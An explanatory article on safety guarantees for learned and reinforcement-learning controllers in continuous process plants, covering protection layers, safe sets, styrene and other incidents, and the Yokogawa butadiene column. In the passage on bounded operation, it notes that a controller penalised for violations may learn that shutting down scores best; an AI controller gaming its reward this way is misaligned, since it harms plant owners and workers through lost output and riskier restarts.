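# Safety guarantees for learned controllers in industrial process control

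## How a continuous plant is kept within its limits

Industrial process control keeps the temperatures, pressures, levels and compositions in a running plant where they should be. For most of the field's history, engineers have written the control rules themselves or derived them from physical equations. A learned controller gets its control rule, or its model of the plant, from recorded data or from training in a simulator. Companies and researchers have begun to give such controllers part of the work, so plant owners need to know what guarantees anyone can give about the result.

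In a continuous process, material flows in and product flows out without a break, often for a year or more between shutdowns, whereas a batch plant starts afresh with every load. A cement kiln is a long, slowly turning steel tube in which powdered limestone and clay travel towards a flame and leave as clinker, lumps that are then ground into cement. In a pulp digester, wood chips sink through hot alkaline liquor, which dissolves the lignin that binds their fibres. A polymer reactor joins small molecules into long chains, which releases heat that has to be removed. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* that the aim in a continuous plant is to hold a steady state, or to follow a planned path from one steady state to another. The plant's operating limits are the ranges within which its temperatures, pressures, levels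 and compositions should stay.

### One temperature and the layers that hold it

The temperature of a heat-producing reactor is a good variable to follow, because the reaction speeds up as it warms and then produces more heat. Researchers often study this problem on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a version whose reactor trips at 175 °C or at a pressure of 3,000 kPa. A trip automatically puts equipment into a state that engineers chose in advance as safe, usually by stopping it.

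A feedback loop connects a temperature sensor to the valve that sets the flow of cooling water. It compares the measured temperature with a target, called the setpoint, and moves the valve according to the size of the error and the error's accumulated sum. A loop that works this way is a PI controller; a PID controller also uses the error's rate of change. Loops respond within seconds, and in Alhazmi's simulation they recalculate every 36 seconds. They need no model of the plant while they run, but they need an accurate sensor and a valve with room left to move, because the loop can't increase cooling once the valve is fully open.

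Engineers therefore add simple logic to the basic control loops. One standard scheme for the Tennessee Eastman plant has override loops that cut production as the reactor pressure nears its trip limit. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defends this style of control and argues that such elements can run complex processes on limited information. In Alhazmi's simulations, the basic loops alone kept the plant within its limits for 48 hours in five disturbance scenarios. In five others, the basic loops alone let the pressure reach the trip limit every time, while the full scheme, with overrides and composition corrections, kept the plant within its limits. Alhazmi chose the disturbances to produce this split, so the counts don't measure how often real plants meet either kind.

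Model predictive control sits above the loop and sets its target, typically every minute or every few minutes. It starts from the plant's current state and uses a model to predict the effects of a sequence of moves over some horizon. It searches for the sequence that stays closest to the desired operating point while keeping every predicted value within the limits. Then it applies the first move, measures the plant again and repeats the process. If the cooling valve is already fully open, a predictive controller can lower the feed rate instead, because its model links the two. If the predictive controller itself fails, the loop below can keep using the last target. Some plants add another layer that recalculates the most profitable operating point every few hours or days.

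Many plants have less than this. *Supervisory control*, a set of slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, describes predictive control as established in refining and petrochemicals but much less common elsewhere than people expected around 1990. It describes manual control as still common.

If the temperature keeps climbing, it crosses an alarm limit, which is set inside the trip limit, and an operator must respond. Automatic layers are bad at recognising false alarms, but people can do this and prevent a needless shutdown, as the Process Improvement Institute (2026) points out. People are also slow. A consultancy article, The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for an action from the control room. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a white paper by the safety consultancy exida, puts an operator's chance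 of success at 90%, provided the operator has training, clear indications and more than 20 minutes to act. The British safety regulator, HSE, likewise assumes one failure in ten in a well-designed system, and one in a hundred at best.

The safety system comes next. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the basic control system that runs the plant. At the trip limit it might shut off the feed and open emergency cooling. Under HSE's guidance, it should be sufficiently independent of ordinary control, because a shared sensor or power supply could disable both at once, and a trip should not normally reset itself. How fast it must act depends on the process. According to Vestal and Falin's *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications*, a safety function must sense the failure and respond quickly enough to mitigate the hazard. The refining trade magazine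 PTQ, in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), calculates process safety time as the time to reach the trip point plus the time then available for the safety function. A reactor that becomes dangerous ten minutes after losing its cooling cannot give the operator 20 minutes to respond. If it reaches its trip point after six minutes, the sensor, logic and valve have four minutes between them to act.

The last protective device on the vessel is a mechanical relief valve, which opens within about a second when the pressure overcomes its spring and needs neither electricity nor software. It responds to pressure rather than temperature, so it protects the steel vessel but does little to control the reaction inside.

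Every layer up to the operator is meant to keep the plant both safe and producing, while the trip protects it by stopping production. *Bounded operation* means staying within the limits while the process keeps producing, for every disturbance in a stated range. *Trivially safe inaction* means meeting the safety limits only because the process is idle or shut down, as when a controller never lets the reactor start.

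### Where learning enters

Learning can supply the model of the plant, the choice of targets, or the valve movements themselves.

A learned model replaces the equations inside a predictive controller. *AI learns to mimic process dynamics*, by Mercangoez, Cortinovis and Dominguez of the automation company ABB, describes a neural network trained to predict the behavior of a paper machine. Its inputs were the stock flow, two steam pressures and three measured disturbances, including machine speed. Its outputs were the dry weight of the paper and two moisture readings. The network was trained on data from a detailed simulator and predicted well on runs outside that data, including the long delays between an actuator and its effect. The engineers caution that if the plant has never run under some operating condition, the data contain no information about it, and no algorithm can supply it. Himmel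 and colleagues add that old data become outdated as equipment fouls and ages, and that experiments to gather new data often require stopping production. If the model is wrong, the predictive controller still enforces its limits, but it does so using predictions that no longer match the plant.

A learned controller can also choose the setpoints and leave the control loops to reach them. Alhazmi tested large reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before answering, in this role. The model could move nine setpoints within fixed bounds, switch on ready-made control loops, start one of four prepared procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing, but it could not move valves directly. A separate program checked each setpoint move or loop change in a six-hour simulation. It vetoed the action if it caused a trip that inaction would have avoided, made a trip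 happen sooner, or cut the margin to the temperature limit below 3 °C when inaction would have left a larger margin. The models stabilised the plant in almost every disturbance that caused a trip under the basic loops, but they also intervened in upsets that would have corrected themselves. The checking simulator started from the plant's exact state and included the active disturbance, which no real control room could match, so the results are an upper bound on performance in a real plant.

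In the third role, direct control, a network reads the measurements and sets the valves. This is the usual goal of reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, mostly in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its rule to maximize the total reward. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews such work on paper machines, distillation columns and wastewater treatment. Speed is part of the attraction. In one batch bioprocess study that the review describes, training took three hours and each decision afterwards took 0.002 seconds, because the network computes its answer directly, while a predictive controller has to search for one.

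Many projects do not fully replace the conventional controller. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that only tune a PID controller, networks with the PID structure built in, and agents that set an economic schedule while a predictive controller below them enforces the limits. The choice affects safety because a bad setpoint still has to pass through a control loop and any bounds around it, whereas an agent in direct control sends a bad output straight to the valve unless engineers add a check. The next automatic defence is then the trip.

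### States, actions and the safe set

A little notation makes the promises precise. Let x be the state of the plant, a list of its temperatures, pressures, levels and compositions at one moment. Let u be the action, such as the valve positions, and w the disturbance, which covers whatever the controller does not choose: a colder feed, a sticking valve, a change in raw material. A model f gives the state one time step later:

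x⁺ = f(x, u, w)

For the Tennessee Eastman plant in Alhazmi's study, the state x has 50 entries and the action u has 12, eleven for valves and one for the speed of a stirrer. The controller receives 41 noisy measurements instead of the true state. X is the set of states within the operating limits, U is the set of actions the equipment allows, and W is the stated range of disturbances. A controller is a rule that turns x into u.

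A plant that is inside X now may be unable to stay there. For example, an invented reactor has an upper limit of 175 °C. Every minute, the reaction changes the temperature T by 0.1 × (T − 150) degrees, cooling can remove up to 2 degrees, and disturbances add or subtract up to 0.5. At 165 °C, the reaction adds 1.5 degrees per minute and the worst disturbance adds 0.5, which full cooling can just offset. At 166 °C, full cooling falls short by 0.1 degrees per minute. If the disturbance persists, the shortfall grows with the temperature, and the reactor passes 175 °C about 25 minutes later despite full cooling. By the time an alarm sounds, it may already be too late to keep the reactor below its limit.

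The safe set S is the collection of states from which some allowed action can keep the plant within its limits from then on. For the invented reactor it ends at 165 °C, ten degrees below the limit. Control theorists call it a control-invariant set, and Devarakonda and colleagues give the usual definition, here with disturbances included. S lies inside X, and

for every x in S there is a u in U such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every w in W.

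The safe set S is the largest set with this property. The formula requires only that a suitable action exist at each state in S, so a given controller may not choose it. Finding S for a real plant takes heavy computation because a reactor has dozens of variables, compared with one in the example.

Predictive control has the same problem at the end of its horizon. A plan can stay within every limit for the next hour and still finish at 166 °C. Designers therefore often add a terminal constraint, which requires the plan to end in a set of states from which they know the plant can continue safely.

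### Four claims that go by the name of guarantee

Papers and vendors use "guarantee" for at least four claims. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks promises to keep a system within limits by their strength, and Devarakonda and colleagues apply the ranking to chemical plants. The ranking covers the worst-case, probabilistic and average claims below. The process industries have long relied on a fourth claim, which concerns separate equipment.

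A *worst-case guarantee* means that x stays within the limits X at every step, whatever sequence of values the disturbance w takes within a stated range W. Robust predictive control can provide this. One common version plans with limits tighter than the real ones, while a second controller keeps the true state inside a "tube" around the plan, so that deviations from the plan stay within the margin. The proof requires a model whose error is within a known bound, disturbances that stay within W, and a starting point from which the controller can succeed. If a heat exchanger fouls and loses half its cooling, f changes, and the proof no longer applies unless the designer's error bound allowed for that much fouling. Bounded operation requires both a worst-case guarantee and that the plant keeps producing.

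A *probabilistic guarantee* promises that the limit holds with at least a stated probability. Engineers write it as a chance constraint:

Pr(x in X) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the tolerated probability of a violation. This claim requires knowing the range of disturbances and how likely each one is. The likelihoods are harder to know, especially for rare disturbances. The strength of the claim also depends on whether δ applies to each time step or to a whole run. The survey by Bloor and colleagues imposes the constraint at each time step. A controller that acts every 36 seconds takes 2,400 steps a day, so a 99% guarantee per step allows an average of 24 steps a day outside the limit. A 99% guarantee that the plant stays within the limit for a whole day is far stricter.

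*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee about the decision to put a trained controller into service. The method tests a controller in simulation, then approves it, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios from a stated mix of 70% normal operation and 30% stress, such as sensor noise, delay and drift. The paper proves that the chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. In simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4% of approved controllers turned out unsafe, against 8.6% for the best rival method. The method is useful to an operator deciding whether to deploy a controller, but an approved controller may still fail in one scenario out of twenty, and the guarantee covers only the stated mix of scenarios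 and controllers that resemble those used for calibration.

An *average guarantee* promises that violations are few in expectation. The designer defines a cost c for each violation and requires that the expected total over a run stay below a threshold d:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

This is the standard form of constrained reinforcement learning. Bloor and colleagues stress that it allows any single violation. If c counts minutes above 175 °C and d is one minute a day, then a reactor that spends 29 days within the limit and 30 minutes above it on the thirtieth meets the requirement. That might be acceptable for an emission allowance, but not for a vessel that fails at a certain temperature. The average is also taken over training conditions, so it applies to the plant only as far as the simulator or the data match the plant.

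The remaining claim, a *backstop guarantee*, is that an independent system will act if the controller fails. It does not cover the controller's behaviour and requires no model of the controller, which makes it attractive for a neural network that nobody can inspect. Engineers still need to know some things about the plant, chiefly how quickly it becomes dangerous and which state is safe to stop in. They must also show that the safety system does not share a weak point with the controller. They express the safety system's reliability as a probability of failure on demand, which the standards for safety systems regulate. The backstop protects people and equipment, but production stops when it acts, so a plant with an excellent safety system and a poor learned controller could be very safe and still shut down often.

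A brochure's claim that "the system guarantees safe operation" could mean any of these. Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. To judge a guarantee, a reader needs the sets X and W, the model f, and the evidence that the real plant fits them.

### Why reinforcement learning alone supplies none of them

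Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the rule that maximises expected reward,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. The limits X appear nowhere in this expression. Designers usually bring them in by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the plant leaves its limits, and the penalty then competes with profit. Suppose that running a reactor five degrees hotter earns one extra unit of reward an hour and causes one violation every 200 hours on average. With a penalty of 100 per violation, the hotter reactor gains one unit an hour and loses half a unit. The best controller, by the measure its designers gave it, runs hot and breaks the limit every eight days or so. A penalty of 300 would reverse the choice, but to pick that number the designer must already know how often violations happen.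 Bloor and colleagues note that good penalty coefficients are hard to find and that strict compliance does not follow from them.

Training with a fixed penalty cannot give a worst-case guarantee, because it averages over the disturbances that happened to occur and does not account for the others. It also does not hold the probability of a violation below any chosen δ. An engineer can estimate that probability afterwards from fresh simulations, as Jang and colleagues do, but the evidence then comes from those simulations and not from the training. A guarantee on the average violation needs a separate constraint with its own threshold, d. Constrained methods add one, often by raising the penalty automatically during training for as long as the average exceeds d. Training cannot provide the backstop, which is a separate set of sensors and valves.

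Trial and error on the plant itself is also dangerous, because a controller that has not yet learned where a limit lies may cross it. Bloor and colleagues write that process plants typically need limits that hold at every step, both during and after training, while the standard constrained methods mostly offer limits that hold on average once training has finished. Training in a simulator removes the danger to the plant during training, but the controller's safety on the plant then depends on how well the simulator matches it.

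This partly explains why deployments remain scarce. The 2025 survey finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and industrial use, and tentatively attributes it to the enormous amount of trial and error that many algorithms need. It reports exceptions, including a controller for acidity in open algae reactors that first learned to imitate a PID controller and then adjusted itself daily on the real system. In November 2026, Jang and colleagues still described reinforcement learning as rare in safety-critical production and blamed the lack of a principled test for deployment. Devarakonda and colleagues call safe reinforcement learning relatively under-explored for chemical processes.

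Existing methods for keeping a learned controller within a plant's limits can be grouped into three families, each of which adds constraints to the training that the reward leaves out. Some researchers tighten the limits by a margin, so that a controller that slightly oversteps the tightened limit still respects the real one. Others use control barrier functions, which restrict each action more tightly as the plant nears the edge of a permitted region. The rest compute a control-invariant set in advance and train or supervise the controller so that the plant stays inside it. All three need a model of the plant, derived from either physics or data.

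## Why doing nothing is not always safe: styrene and self-heating reactors

In the early hours of 7 May 2020, styrene in a storage tank at an idle plastics plant in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, heated itself until it boiled. The plant's owner, LG Polymers, used styrene to make polystyrene, but had stopped production on the night of 24 March because of the Covid-19 lockdown. The tank, known as M6, held 1,937 tonnes of the liquid. The escaping vapour killed 12 people and sent 585 to hospital, according to the state inquiry's report, the High-Power Committee's *The Styrene Vapour Release Accident at M/s LG Polymers India Pvt. Ltd* (2020).

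Styrene molecules slowly link into polystyrene by themselves. This releases heat, which makes the liquid react faster. Suppliers add an inhibitor, TBC, which interrupts the growing chains until it runs out. In normal times LG Polymers used its styrene quickly, and most deliveries already contained TBC. The company told the inquiry that it had added none of its own to tank M6 for ten years, and the committee thought that only continuous production had kept this from causing trouble. When the lockdown stopped production, the tank lost what had in effect been one of its safeguards, and the styrene stood for 44 days.

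The only thermometer in tank M6 sat 0.7 metres above the floor, in liquid about seven metres deep, and read about 17 °C, so the operators believed that the tank was cold. Until late 2019, a floating pipe had returned chilled styrene near the surface, and the styrene mixed the tank as it sank. Then hardened polymer jammed the float, and the company fitted a pipe that released the chilled liquid 0.3 metres above the floor. After that, the refrigeration repeatedly cooled the bottom layer and left the top warm. A neighbouring tank with three thermometers was about 20 degrees warmer at the top than at the bottom. From this difference, the committee estimated that M6's top layer was at about 35 °C, while its technical advisers calculated nearly 42 °C.

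The inhibitor runs out much faster in warm liquid. For the conditions recorded at the bottom of the tank, the committee's formula gave at least 549 days of safe storage. At 40 °C, the same amount of TBC would last about five weeks, and the committee believed that the top layer held less of it. One measurement, the polymer content of the styrene, did give a warning. It rose from 16 parts per million on 1 April to 45 on 7 April, 320 on 28 April and 437 on 2 May. Managers treated this as a product quality issue and took no action.

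On 6 May the operators switched off the refrigeration at 3:45 pm because they ran it only by day. A security camera recorded vapour leaving the tank at 2:42 the next morning, and the thermometer reading began to climb rapidly at 3:02. The company said that the camera's clock ran 12 minutes behind the control system's. Even allowing for that, vapour was escaping for eight minutes before the only temperature reading changed much. The reading peaked at 153.7 °C that night, and the technical advisers estimated that the tank lost about 818 tonnes of styrene.

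The committee listed many causes, including the piping, the single thermometer, the part-time refrigeration and the age of the tank. It also blamed the company for using its ordinary operating procedure throughout the lockdown, with no separate one for idle tanks. A committee of India's National Green Tribunal, quoted in the environmental network IPEN's *India’s National Green Tribunal identifies LG’s disregard for safety as the cause*, similarly concluded that neither LG Polymers nor its Korean parent had experience of keeping full styrene tanks idle for weeks. The state committee suspected that rust and fallen lumps of polymer had helped to start the reaction, but nobody had yet examined the inside of the tank.

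### Two curves that cross three times

A reaction's speed rises steeply with temperature, while the heat that a cooling surface carries away rises only in proportion to the temperature difference across it. A standard test reactor makes the consequence easy to calculate. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) uses it to train and test controllers. It is a simulated 100-litre stirred tank with a cooling jacket, and enough feed flows through to replace the contents once a minute. The controller sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K and has to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K, or about 72 to 82 °C. With the published parameters, the equations are

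dc/dt = (1 − c) − kc

dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209kc − 2.09(T − Tc)

Here c is the concentration of unreacted material in moles per litre, T is the reactor temperature, Tc is the coolant temperature, and time runs in minutes. The second equation adds up the heat exchanged with the feed, the heat from the reaction and the heat lost to the coolant. The reaction rate k equals 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × e^(−8750/T), which doubles from 1.0 per minute at 350 K to 2.0 per minute at 360 K.

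Suppose the coolant stays at 300 K. The reactor is in balance when neither c nor T changes, which happens where

209 × k/(1 + k) = 3.09T − 978

The left side is the heat released. It climbs slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens when little unreacted material remains. The right side is the heat removed, which is a straight line. The two cross at three temperatures:

| Balance point | Share of feed converted | Extra heat released per degree | Extra heat removed per degree | Behaviour |
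|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324.5 K (51 °C) | 12% | 1.9 | 3.1 | Stable |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 50% | 3.7 | 3.1 | Unstable, drifts away |
| 369.7 K (97 °C) | 79% | 2.2 | 3.1 | Unstable, oscillates |

The middle point, 350 K, lies at the centre of the permitted range. If the reactor warms by one degree from there, the heat released by the reaction increases by more than the heat removed by cooling, so the temperature keeps rising. If it cools by one degree, the heat released falls by more than the heat removed, so the temperature keeps falling. The reactor can stay at 350 K only if something keeps adjusting the coolant.

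If the controller fails and the coolant stays at 300 K, a rise of one degree takes the reactor past its 355 K limit in about 25 seconds. The controller in the study acts every six seconds, so it could have made about four moves in that time. The temperature then peaks near 433 K (160 °C), 78 degrees above the limit. The reactor has to withstand this peak before it runs short of reactant and settles at 324.5 K. A fall of one degree takes it directly to the same temperature, which is below the lower limit.

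The upper point can be unstable even though the cooling gains more per degree than the reaction, because that comparison assumes that the concentration has already adjusted to the new temperature. The adjustment takes time, so a small temperature rise speeds up the reaction before the reactant has thinned out. The reactor can then overheat, use up its reactant, cool, refill with fresh feed and overheat again. *Thermal instability and runaway criteria* (2012) finds that earlier researchers ignored this delay when they used a steady heat balance to classify operating points of a nitroglycerine reactor as safe. The paper's simulations place one of those points in the unstable region.

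*Oscillatory thermal instability* (2011) applies a stirred-reactor model of this kind to the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a pesticide plant's storage tank of methyl isocyanate heated itself and released its contents. The model assumes a well-mixed liquid. M6 was in layers and had no fresh feed, so the test reactor's numbers don't apply to it, but its temperature depended on the same balance between heating and cooling. Insulation made M6's heat-removal line almost flat, and refrigeration at the floor did little to cool the top layer. Once the inhibitor in that layer was gone, there was little to slow the reaction.

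### Freezing, tripping and never starting

"Doing nothing" can mean that a controller freezes its outputs, that a trip stops the plant, or that nobody starts the plant. These have different effects and are safe under different conditions.

A controller that freezes its outputs keeps sending its last command. This is safe if the plant is near a stable balance point and likely disturbances cannot push it past a limit before someone takes over. It is unsafe for the test reactor at 350 K. Safety also depends on which layer freezes. If a supervisory controller freezes a temperature setpoint, the loop below it still adjusts the cooling valve, which may hold the reactor at a point that would otherwise be unstable.

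An emergency shutdown is meant to bring a process quickly and safely to a stable state, according to *Key Principles for Operating Procedures*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. So such a shutdown is safe only if a stable state exists and the plant can reach it without harm.

At one high-pressure polyethylene reactor, a sudden stop failed the second condition. This kind of reactor turns ethylene gas into plastic under great pressure, and the gas can decompose violently if control fails. Gary Rathwell, an automation engineer who led the project, describes it in PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*. By 1980 the reactor had model-based digital control. If that control failed, an operator couldn't manage the pressure quickly enough to prevent the kind of release that had broken windows a mile away. But an abrupt shutdown would probably have destroyed the building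 that housed the ethylene compressors and killed everyone inside. The engineers therefore wrote automatic sequences that identified the plant's state and then ramped the pressure down, held it, or resumed circulation. This is one engineer's recollection, told as part of an argument against regulating AI in plants, but it describes a real design problem, since a "kill switch" for the controller is useful only if something else then controls the pressure.

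A pulp mill's recovery boiler shows how much design can go into a shutdown. It burns black liquor, the liquid left over from cooking wood chips, to recover the chemicals and raise steam. A pool of molten salts called smelt, at 925 to 980 °C, collects on the furnace floor, surrounded by water-filled tubes. If a tube leaks onto the smelt, the water can flash into steam and explode. *Black Liquor Recovery Boilers* (Parrish, 1998) compares the energy from one pound of water to that of half a pound of TNT.

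When an operator suspects a leak, the emergency procedure sounds an evacuation alarm, cuts off all fuel, reduces the air to the burning bed and shuts off every water supply. It also opens valves that drain all but the lowest eight feet (2.4 metres) of water from the boiler in about 20 minutes. The remaining water keeps the tubes around the floor from overheating. Another valve then opens to release the remaining pressure. Simply turning everything off would leave a boiler full of water leaking onto molten salt. A cement kiln also needs a shutdown procedure prepared in advance, because its hot shell can bend if it stops turning.

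Leaving a plant shut down is safe if the equipment is empty, or if whatever remains inside is stable and stays isolated from heat. M6 was full of a reactive liquid. In October 2002, a distillation column that met neither condition exploded at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, injuring three workers. It had been shut down for five weeks, and staff thought it was isolated and on standby, according to a digest on start-ups and shutdowns from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). The column still held 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes, and steam leaking through manual valves heated the chemical until it decomposed in a runaway reaction. The CSB advises plants to keep monitoring temperature and pressure in standby equipment and to specify when staff must empty it.

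### Every stop leads to a start

After a trip, someone normally has to restart the plant, and starting up is more dangerous than running. Accidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation, according to a figure the CSB's digest cites from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The digest also cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of the incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

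These figures are weaker than their frequent repetition suggests. The CCPS book with the "five times" figure dates from 1995 and relies on an insurance broker's 1992 compilation of large property losses. The CSB's digest does not explain whether the figure compares accidents per hour or total accidents. It also says that most process accidents happen during start-up, but AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) counts only three start-ups of continuous equipment among the 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998. Those three killed 22 people. They make up 8% of the incidents, which is roughly the share that a fivefold hourly risk would produce if plants spent about 2% of their time starting up. This makes the hourly reading more plausible, but the CSB chooses which accidents to investigate, so its cases are a poor sample. The sources do agree that the risk is higher during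 start-up.

AIChE lists several reasons why start-up is dangerous: vague instructions, inexperienced staff, valves left in the wrong position, pressure to resume production and tired operators. A continuous plant may start up so rarely that few people there have practised it. CSB (2005), a bulletin for plants about to restart, adds that operators run many normally automatic systems by hand during start-up. Equipment also deteriorates while it stands idle. AIChE (2020), written as plants prepared to reopen during the pandemic, warned of corrosion, instruments stuck from disuse, bypassed alarms and gas detectors that might no longer work. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) also calls start-up a particularly vulnerable time.

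Two of the CSB's cases are especially relevant to new controllers. At Bayer CropScience in West Virginia in 2008, a pesticide unit exploded and killed two people during a restart after a long outage to upgrade its control system. The company had not tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and the operators had too little training on the new system. At BP Amoco in Georgia in 2001, a failed start-up attempt left an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic in a waste vessel. The plastic decomposed and built up pressure. Twelve hours after the attempt, three workers were trying to open the vessel when its cover blew off and killed them.

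A controller that causes needless trips exposes people to the risks of extra shutdowns and restarts, even if every trip works perfectly. If it was trained on records of steady running, it may also help little during the restart.

### Staying within limits while producing

We can write the difference between trivially safe inaction and bounded operation in the earlier notation, where x is the plant's state, u the action, w the disturbance and f the model. "Always within limits" is the worst-case guarantee that x stays in X for every sequence of disturbances in W.

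An idle plant meets it if there is a fixed idle action u₀ and a set of idle states X₀ inside X such that

f(x, u₀, w) is in X₀ for every x in X₀ and every w in W.

Under this condition, a plant that starts idle and within limits stays that way with nobody adjusting anything. It is the safe-set condition with the choice of action removed. An empty vessel usually meets it. M6 did not, because its inhibitor was running out and its top layer was warm. The state x has to include both the remaining inhibitor and the top layer's temperature, even though nobody measured that temperature.

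Bounded operation keeps the requirement on X and adds a production floor. If p(x, u) is the output in one step, then over any window of N steps

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N ≥ p_min, for every sequence of disturbances in W.

The window should be long enough to allow a short, sensible pause, which a floor for every minute would forbid, and short enough to rule out the months of idleness that a floor averaged over a year would permit. A very narrow range W makes the guarantee easy to meet, but the guarantee then covers little of what happens in a real plant. W should still exclude a total loss of cooling water, because probably no controller can keep a heat-producing reactor running through one. The designers should leave that event to the trip.

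Without a production floor, a controller for the test reactor can meet the safety limit while making almost nothing. Suppose that only the upper limit of 355 K applies, and that the controller always sets the coolant to its minimum of 285 K. The equations then have a single balance point, near 308 K (35 °C), where the reactor converts about 3% of its feed instead of 50%. The temperature never crosses the limit, so the controller counts as perfectly safe. The study's lower limit of 345 K rules out this operating point, so it serves as a rough production floor.

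The cold reactor is also less safe than it appears from its record. It holds about 0.97 moles of unreacted material per litre, enough to heat the contents by roughly 200 degrees if it all reacted at once, compared with about 105 degrees at 350 K. By doing nothing, the controller has nearly doubled the stored chemical energy, and safety depends on the coolant continuing to flow.

A count of violations hides this kind of failure. One controller might run a plant for 8,000 hours a year and briefly cross a limit twice, while another trips the plant at every small upset, runs it for 3,000 hours and never crosses a limit. The second has the better count, although its plant makes less than half as much and restarts far more often. A learning algorithm that is penalised for violations and rewarded little for production may likewise learn that stopping is the easiest way to score well. Dividing violations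 by tonnes produced helps a little, because a plant that makes nothing then has no defined score.

Several other numbers belong beside the count:

- output, compared with the same plant under its usual controller
- hours in operation, with the number of trips and restarts
- how often a safety filter or an operator overrode the controller
- the size and duration of each violation
- the range of disturbances in the test
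- the score of a controller that deliberately does nothing

If the do-nothing controller also finishes without a violation, the test shows that the plant is stable but reveals little about the learned controller's skill.

Controllers that keep the plant running without safety violations can still differ in how much they produce. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* compares three controllers with different rewards but the same safety checks. All three kept the reactor within its safe set in all 500 test runs. The controller whose reward covered only safety had an average production score of 964,148. Adding a production reward raised the score to 985,552, and adding a preferred temperature zone as well raised it to 996,982, about 3% more than the safety-only controller.

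### Why engineers still trust the trip

Stopping is still the right response to many hazards, largely because it is simple. A basic trip compares one measurement with a limit and moves a few valves if the limit is crossed. Engineers can list everything it is supposed to do and test each item, which they can't do for a neural network with thousands of possible input combinations. A controller that must keep the plant producing through a crisis can also go wrong in many more ways.

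Recovery boilers support this view. Parrish reports that devices that cut the fuel when the water is low have greatly reduced the number of boilers that burn dry. In February 2016 a tube in a boiler at Prince George, British Columbia, leaked directly onto the smelt bed, and it would have made no sense to keep the boiler running. The British Columbia Safety Authority's *Incident Summary (Reference 5574511)* records an emergency shutdown, no injuries and two damaged sections of tube.

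Stopping often makes financial sense too. Parrish puts the cost of replacing a boiler, in 1998 dollars, at $18 million for a small one and $40 million for a large one, and the mill's daily revenue at $200,000 with the small boiler and $1 million with the large one. A one-day stop therefore pays for itself if it has at least a one in 90 chance of saving the small boiler, or one in 40 of saving the large one. Longer stops need better odds, but the calculation leaves out the risk to the lives of people nearby. An operator who sees a credible sign of a leak shouldn't hesitate over lost production.

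That trust has to be based on testing. At a Fibreboard Corporation pulp mill in July 1987, an employee activated the rapid drain after the boiler had run low on water. According to the *Accident Report Detail* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, the drain failed while water kept flowing in. About 80 minutes later, water reached the smelt and caused a fatal explosion. Parrish recommends testing every safety system at the annual inspection. The American Forest & Paper Association publishes a model checklist, *Example of Recovery Boiler Functional Trip Checks* (2021), meant to give owners and operators confidence that the system will work as designed.

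A simple automatic action might have helped at Visakhapatnam as well. The High-Power Committee concluded that M6 should have had refrigeration that switched on automatically when the temperature rose. Such a device is as easy to check as a trip, though it protects the tank by starting equipment. It would also have needed a thermometer near the top of the liquid, because the one M6 had would have read 17 °C and the refrigeration would have stayed off.

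## The butadiene column in Yokkaichi: reinforcement learning behind fixed limits

In January 2022 a reinforcement learning controller took over two valves on a distillation column at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The controller came from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. Yokogawa (2023) calls this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, based on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. The controller sets the valve positions without a conventional control loop beneath it.

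### Two valves, every 15 minutes

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber in tyres, seals and hoses. Butadiene arrives mixed with other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The column separates them by repeated boiling and condensing, and a heat exchanger called a reboiler supplies the heat. The reboiler can use waste heat, which saves steam.

The two valves regulate that waste heat. Operators wanted to use as much of it as possible while keeping the column's liquid near a target level, because swings in the level spoil the product. A sudden shower or snowfall could upset the balance. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, around the clock.

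The plant's engineers had already tried and failed to automate the job with PID loops and with advanced process control, the industry's term for model predictive control and similar methods. Kobuchi (2025), in *YOKOGAWAのAI技術と省エネルギー*, a set of slides on AI and energy saving, attributes the failure to the process. When a process seldom settles, or responds very differently under different conditions, a predictive controller needs many complicated models. Kobuchi works for Yokogawa, and neither company has published a comparison with a freshly designed predictive controller. The failed attempts show that this team could not automate the valves by conventional means, but another team might have.

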